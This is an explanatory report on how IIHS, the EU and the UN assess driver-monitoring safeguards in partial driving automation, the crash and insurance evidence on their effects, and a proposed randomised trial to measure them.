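On 12 March 2024, nine days after the Philadelphia crash, IIHS published its first ratings of partial automation safeguards. The 14 systems it tested included BlueCruise in the Mustang Mach-E. IIHS (2022) had announced the programme two years earlier and hoped to publish the first ratings within the year. The European Union has since made distraction warnings compulsory in new cars, and the United Nations has written rules for approving partial automation. All of these bodies check how a car responds to an inattentive driver. Researchers cannot yet tell from crash and insurance records whether better responses prevent crashes.

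### What IIHS requires

The test protocol, IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), covers seven categories and gives a system demerits wherever it falls short. A system with up to 9 demerits is rated "good", up to 29 "acceptable", up to 49 "marginal", and more than 49 "poor".

| Category | What a "good" score requires | Demerits for a "poor" score |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Alerts within 15 seconds when the eyes look down, when the head tilts down, and when the hands are off the wheel holding an object | 30 |
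| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then a third kind or a slowdown within 20 | 30 |
| Emergency procedures | A slowdown within 35 seconds, a call for help, and a lockout for the rest of the drive | 30 |
| Automated lane changes | The driver starts or confirms each one | 5 |
| Moving off after a stop | The car waits for the driver after two minutes, or sooner if the driver isn't looking ahead | 5 |
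| Cooperative steering | Lane centring stays on while the driver steers within the lane | 10 |
| Safety features | The system won't run with the driver unbelted, or with emergency braking or lane departure features off | 50 |

IIHS engineers also try to fool the monitor. They cover the camera with black foil, drape cheesecloth over the test driver's face and strap an ankle weight to the steering wheel. A foam block the size of a phone keeps the driver's hands busy. A system gets no credit for tracking the driver's eyes unless it also reacts to a covered lens. Engineers run most tests three times and count the worst result.

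IIHS tests in daylight and fair weather on straight roads, and the driver wears no sunglasses when the test involves eye tracking. These conditions are easy for a camera, but both BlueCruise crashes happened at night.

A larger weakness is that the driver in every test looks down continuously until the test ends. The tests therefore can't detect whether a brief glance at the road resets a system's timer. The NTSB later criticised BlueCruise for resetting its timer after a 0.2-second glance.

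### The first ratings

Only Lexus Teammate earned an acceptable rating. Super Cruise and the hands-on version of ProPILOT Assist were rated marginal, and the other 11 systems were rated poor. IIHS reports that when the driver looked down and held the block, Teammate gave visual and audible alerts after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16 seconds. Super Cruise was the only system with all three emergency procedures, while three systems from Lexus and Genesis had none.

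These overall ratings are an imperfect guide to how well a system keeps drivers attentive. A poor score for safety features brings 50 demerits, which makes a system poor overall however well it monitors the driver. Eight of the 11 systems rated poor overall also scored poor for safety features. IIHS lists the category scores on its website, so readers can assess attention separately from safety features.

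| System | Demerits for monitoring, reminders and emergency procedures | Demerits for everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link (hands-on) | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| GM Super Cruise | 30 | 16 | 46 |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 (hands-free) | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Ford BlueCruise | 20 | 53 | 73 |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | 40 | 70 | 110 |
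| Tesla Autopilot | 65 | 65 | 130 |

BlueCruise did as well as the best-rated system in the three categories on driver attention. With a good score for safety features, it would have had 23 demerits and an acceptable rating. Yet its software had recently classified two drivers as attentive in the last five seconds before fatal crashes. The one relevant fault IIHS found was that BlueCruise did not detect that the test driver's hands were holding the block, which matters because the Philadelphia driver was probably holding a phone.

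IIHS expected rapid improvement, some of it through software updates, and noted that it had tested the Teslas before the December 2023 recall. But its ratings page still lists only the same 14 systems, in cars no newer than the 2024 model year. IIHS announced no new safeguard ratings in its news items from May to October 2026. The ratings page also lists a requirement that the automation must not work above 80 mph, which is not in the 2024 protocol.

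### The research behind the criteria

Much of the reasoning comes from *Addressing driver disengagement and proper system use*, a set of design recommendations that Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino of IIHS published in 2021. The evidence is much stronger for some criteria than for others.

The requirement to keep other safety features on has the best support, because researchers have measured how those features affect crashes. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) cites studies in which automatic emergency braking with a collision warning cut rear-end crashes by up to 50%. Lane departure features cut the crashes they target by about 7% to 12%. A driver who used partial automation with emergency braking off would give up a proven benefit for an unproven one. This justifies the requirement's heavy weighting, although the requirement has little to do with over-trust.

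The evidence on attention reminders covers drivers' responses, not crashes. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Politis, Brewster and Pollick in which drivers were more likely to respond when several kinds of alert came at once. This supports combining sound, light and vibration, but not waiting ten seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 310 metres. NHTSA's earlier study favoured prompts after two seconds over prompts after seven.

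The evidence for lockouts comes from small studies, including the month-long Tesla study, which had 16 lockouts. IIHS asks manufacturers whether and how their lockouts work instead of testing them.

Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation* describes an IIHS study that gives some support to cooperative steering, in which the system stays on when the driver makes small steering corrections. Drivers with such systems were more likely to stay engaged. But the study compared people who used different systems, so differences between the drivers or their cars may explain part of the result.

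### What Europe and the United Nations require

Since 7 July 2026, the European Union has required every new car, van, bus and lorry to have a system that warns a distracted driver, whether or not the vehicle has partial automation. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) applied the rule to new vehicle types from 7 July 2024.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require the system to warn drivers who look too long at an area more than 30 degrees below eye level, which typically includes their lap and knees. By default, this area excludes the windows and windscreen, a 10-degree margin around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to either side. The warning must come within 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, and within six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. Manufacturers may add 1.5 seconds for difficult conditions that they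 have declared in advance.

A phone held at the top of the steering wheel, as in Philadelphia, would probably fall within the margin around the windscreen and trigger no warning. Short looks at the road can also prevent a warning. Manufacturers are only required to ignore a flicker of the eyes away from the area and back if it lasts 50 milliseconds or less, though they may choose a longer limit. In a car with the minimum limit, a driver could repeatedly look at a phone for 3.4 seconds and the road for 0.2 without a warning, and so spend 94% of the time looking away from the road.

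A review on the European Commission's website had already noted that drivers commonly glance back and forth between the road and a distracting task. One limit it found in earlier research was a total of two seconds looking away in any six. Based on only the last five seconds of his gaze record, the San Antonio driver would have passed that limit at least 2.6 seconds before the crash. An alert then might have come too late, but a monitor using such a limit would also have alerted him more often earlier in the drive.

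The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2023) complained that the draft rules were too lenient. The Commission responded in the regulation that the technology was immature and the requirements had to be "realistic and attainable". It plans to adopt stricter requirements by July 2027 that will address intermittent distraction and mental distraction.

The most important provision for partial automation lets the car turn off the distraction warning while it is steering and controlling its speed, as long as the assistance has its own "appropriate driver monitoring system". UN Regulation 171, which covers what the UN calls driver control assistance systems, then sets the limits for cars approved under it.

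| | EU distraction warning | UN Regulation 171 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | All driving above 20 km/h, with an exemption for partial automation | While partial automation is on |
| First alert for a continuous look away | 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h | 5 seconds |
| Repeated short looks | Not covered until the planned revision | The manufacturer must have a strategy |
| If the driver doesn't respond | The warning may intensify | The alerts must escalate until the car stops |
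| Can the driver switch the warning off? | Yes, until the next time the car starts | Only by giving up the assistance |

A driver looking down at 100 km/h could therefore travel about 97 metres before a warning when steering by hand, and 139 metres with the assistance on. Regulation 171 is otherwise the stricter of the two, because it treats looking at anything irrelevant to driving as distraction and can withdraw the assistance. In March 2026 the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted Regulation 183, a distraction-warning rule based on the EU's approach, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025).

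Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but its limit of ten seconds of looking away in any 30-second period addresses repeated glances away from the road, a problem the EU has postponed dealing with. A driver who repeatedly looked at a phone for 4.8 seconds and then at the road for 0.2 seconds would never trigger BlueCruise's original timer, but would reach Euro NCAP's limit after 10.4 seconds.

All of these bodies mainly check that the alert goes off. In the EU's spot-check test, a person sits in the driver's seat and stares at fixed points such as the glove box and the gear lever while technicians watch for the warning. By default, this person wears no glasses or hat and has no facial hair. Scripted tests like this compare cars fairly and repeatably, but none of them measures whether ordinary owners watch the road more. A car could pass them and its owner could still learn, like the drivers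 in the Tesla study, to respond to each alert and carry on as before.

### What crash and insurance records show

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, analyses insurance claims. In 2021 it compared Nissan Rogues and BMWs that had partial automation with the same models without it. Cicchino summarises the results. Rogues with emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without it, and adding partial automation brought no further reduction. In BMWs, emergency braking went with a 13% reduction, and adding adaptive cruise control with a 25% one. Partial automation again added nothing. (The gain from cruise control may not be real, because BMW fitted a more capable version of emergency braking to those cars.)

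Insurance claims include car-park scrapes, which motorway assistance can't prevent. Cicchino therefore used police reports from 17 states and looked only at the rear-end and lane departure crashes that partial automation might prevent. For each type of crash, she compared cars that had partial automation with cars that had only the corresponding crash-avoidance feature. A ratio of 0.75 means 25% fewer crashes per mile.

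| Crashes | Motorways and similar roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80) |
| Rogue, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00) | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |
| BMW, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68 to 1.17) | No significant difference |

The first column shows about a quarter fewer of these crashes for Nissan Rogues with partial automation, but something other than the automation was probably responsible, such as the headlights or the kind of person who pays extra for the option. The Rogues with partial automation did at least as well on slow roads, where drivers seldom use it and the steering works only behind another vehicle. Their advantage in lane departure crashes was also larger in the dark, and some Rogues had better headlights than others.

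This check is good but not conclusive, because Cicchino knew the cars' total mileage but not which roads they were driven on. If owners with partial automation did more of their driving on motorways, they would have fewer crashes on slow roads because they used those roads less, and the real benefit on motorways would be larger than the table shows. The cars were also early designs, from the 2013 to 2019 model years.

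Other studies also found little or no benefit. Leslie and colleagues, whom Cicchino cites, found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between GM vehicles with and without Super Cruise. Goodall adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for the amount of motorway driving and found a smaller gap between driving with and without Autopilot than Tesla had reported. However, a study of Cadillac drivers found that they braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving manually in similar conditions.

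Based on the BMW and Nissan studies, IIHS president David Harkey called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024). The comparison goes slightly too far, since power windows don't tempt people to stop watching the road. IIHS had not changed its view by June 2026, when its head of vehicle research, Jessica Jermakian, said of adaptive cruise control and lane centring that "we don't see a benefit" (Motor1, *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*).

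The records don't show that partial automation causes more crashes overall either. Drivers' extra distraction may roughly offset the extra help from the car, or both effects may be too small to detect.

### Why nobody has measured what safeguards do

All of these studies compare cars with and without partial automation. To learn whether safeguards work, researchers would have to compare otherwise similar systems with stronger and weaker safeguards. No published study appears to have linked stronger safeguards to fewer crashes in this way.

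One obstacle is that a safeguard could affect few crashes. Cicchino calculates that in 2021 only 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States were rear-end or unintentional lane departure crashes on interstate motorways. If drivers used partial automation for half of their miles there, the technology could affect at most 3% of all crashes. If better monitoring prevented a third of those, which would be a great success, total crashes would fall by 1%.

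A standard formula gives the number of crashes needed to detect such a change. If the safeguard multiplies the crash rate by r, and two equal groups of cars drive the same distance, the group without it must have about

7.85 × (1 + 1/r) / (ln r)²

crashes for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. For a 1% reduction (r = 0.99), that is about 156,000 crashes, or more than 300,000 in both groups together. Cicchino's motorway analysis of lane departures included 69 crashes by Rogues with partial automation.

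The expected effect is larger if researchers count only motorway crashes, but they then need to know when the system was on, and most can tell only whether the car had it. According to figures that Cicchino cites, drivers of 28% of the vehicles with Super Cruise in one study never used it. Nearly half of those who did use it had it on for less than a tenth of the distance they drove on suitable roads. Drivers also tend to switch such systems off on sharp curves, where cars are more likely to run off the road, so the miles driven with the system on are easier than those driven without it.

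Carmakers also change several things at once, which makes the effect of an attention alert hard to isolate. HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) comes closest. Mazdas with a package of crash-avoidance features had 16% fewer collision claims than Mazdas with none of them. When the package also included Driver Attention Alert, the reduction was 13%. Claims for damage to other people's property were down 30% without the alert and 23% with it.

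HLDI doesn't conclude that the alert made things worse, although its results would suggest that if taken literally. Mazda introduced the alert only in 2021, on cars that already had the rest of the package, and few recent cars without any of these features were available for comparison. The alert is also a weak test of driver monitoring. It estimates fatigue from the car's forward-facing camera and other vehicle data, without a cabin camera. It starts working only after about 20 minutes at 41 to 86 mph, and suggests taking a break when it detects fatigue.

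Crash reports can't supply the missing evidence. An August 2026 IIHS study found that police usually fail to record that a driver was talking, texting or fiddling with a phone.

### Whether drivers switch the alerts off

Strict monitoring may annoy drivers so much that they turn it off, as they have done with other features. Cicchino cites research showing that only about half of drivers keep lane departure prevention on, even in cars that remember the setting. HLDI mentions an IIHS study in which a large majority of Mazda drivers with traffic sign recognition had disabled its audible speeding warning.

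Drivers seem to accept camera-based attention alerts much more readily. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 owners of Subarus with a camera that monitors the driver even when no automation is on. Of those who used it, 97% had received a distraction alert in the past 30 days, yet 87% of all owners said they drove with the monitoring system on for most or all trips. Only 4% had turned it off in their settings, mainly because it gave too many alerts and annoyed them. Of all owners, 70% would want it again, and 64% of those who drove with it on agreed that it made them safer drivers.

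These are drivers' own opinions, and drivers who feel safer may not be safer. The 4% may also matter disproportionately, because Cox and colleagues think people who receive many alerts are likely to benefit most. If those 4% were four times as likely as everyone else to crash because of distraction, they would account for about 14% of such crashes.

Drivers thought some alerts were false. Cox and colleagues attribute this partly to drivers misunderstanding what should trigger an alert. A clearer explanation might therefore make the alerts more acceptable without making them less strict, but it would not help where the sensor is at fault, as when Autopilot alerted drivers whose hands were already on the wheel.

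The objection is strongest for warnings like the EU's, which a driver can switch off without giving anything up. With partial automation, the carmaker can make the assistance available only with monitoring, as Regulation 171 requires. An annoyed driver must then put up with the alerts, drive without assistance or cheat the sensor. There is little reason in the crash records to think that partial automation prevents many crashes, so driving without it is probably not a serious loss. Cheating is more worrying, so it is sensible for IIHS to test systems with foil and an ankle weight. If the sensors are accurate, the objection does not defeat the case for stricter monitoring, including the NTSB's 2026 recommendation to count short looks together.

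### A trial that could measure the effect

Cicchino recommends studies that record when drivers use the automation, using data from owners' cars or field trials. That would solve the exposure problem, but cautious people might still choose cars with stricter monitoring. A randomised trial would avoid this, and carmakers that update their cars remotely could run one cheaply.

A carmaker could take several hundred thousand cars of one model, all with a cabin camera and the same software, and randomly assign each to keep its current monitoring or receive a stricter version. The stricter version might add up short glances away from the road and escalate sooner. Everything else, including the steering, braking and messages to owners, should be the same in both groups. No driver would get weaker monitoring than before.

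The researchers should count crashes in all driving, including trips without the assistance, and keep every car in its assigned group. The results would then include the effects of any drivers abandoning the assistance or finding ways around the camera because of stricter alerts. Insurance claims could supplement the cars' own reports, which miss some crashes. Counting crashes separately on motorways, on other roads and within 30 seconds of switching the assistance off would show where any effect came from.

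Such a trial would still have to be very large. By the same formula, detecting a 20% reduction in crashes requires about 640 crashes across both groups. Tesla's figures for Full Self-Driving show one major collision per 5.3 million miles. At that rate, the trial would need almost four billion miles of assisted driving, or about two years' use by the North American owners in Tesla's European submission. Detecting a 10% reduction would take about 16 billion miles. A trial that counted minor crashes or emergency braking could be shorter because these are more common, but a change in them might not mean a similar change in fatal crashes.

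The researchers could not tell from crash counts alone why the safeguard worked or failed. To find out, they could record gaze throughout the trips, as Reagan and colleagues did with the Volvos, and invite a random sample from each group to a test track after six months. Drivers would first say what they expected the car to do about an obstacle in the lane, then encounter one it could not handle. If the drivers with stricter monitoring watched the road more but still waited for the car to brake, the safeguard would have improved their attention without correcting their over-trust.
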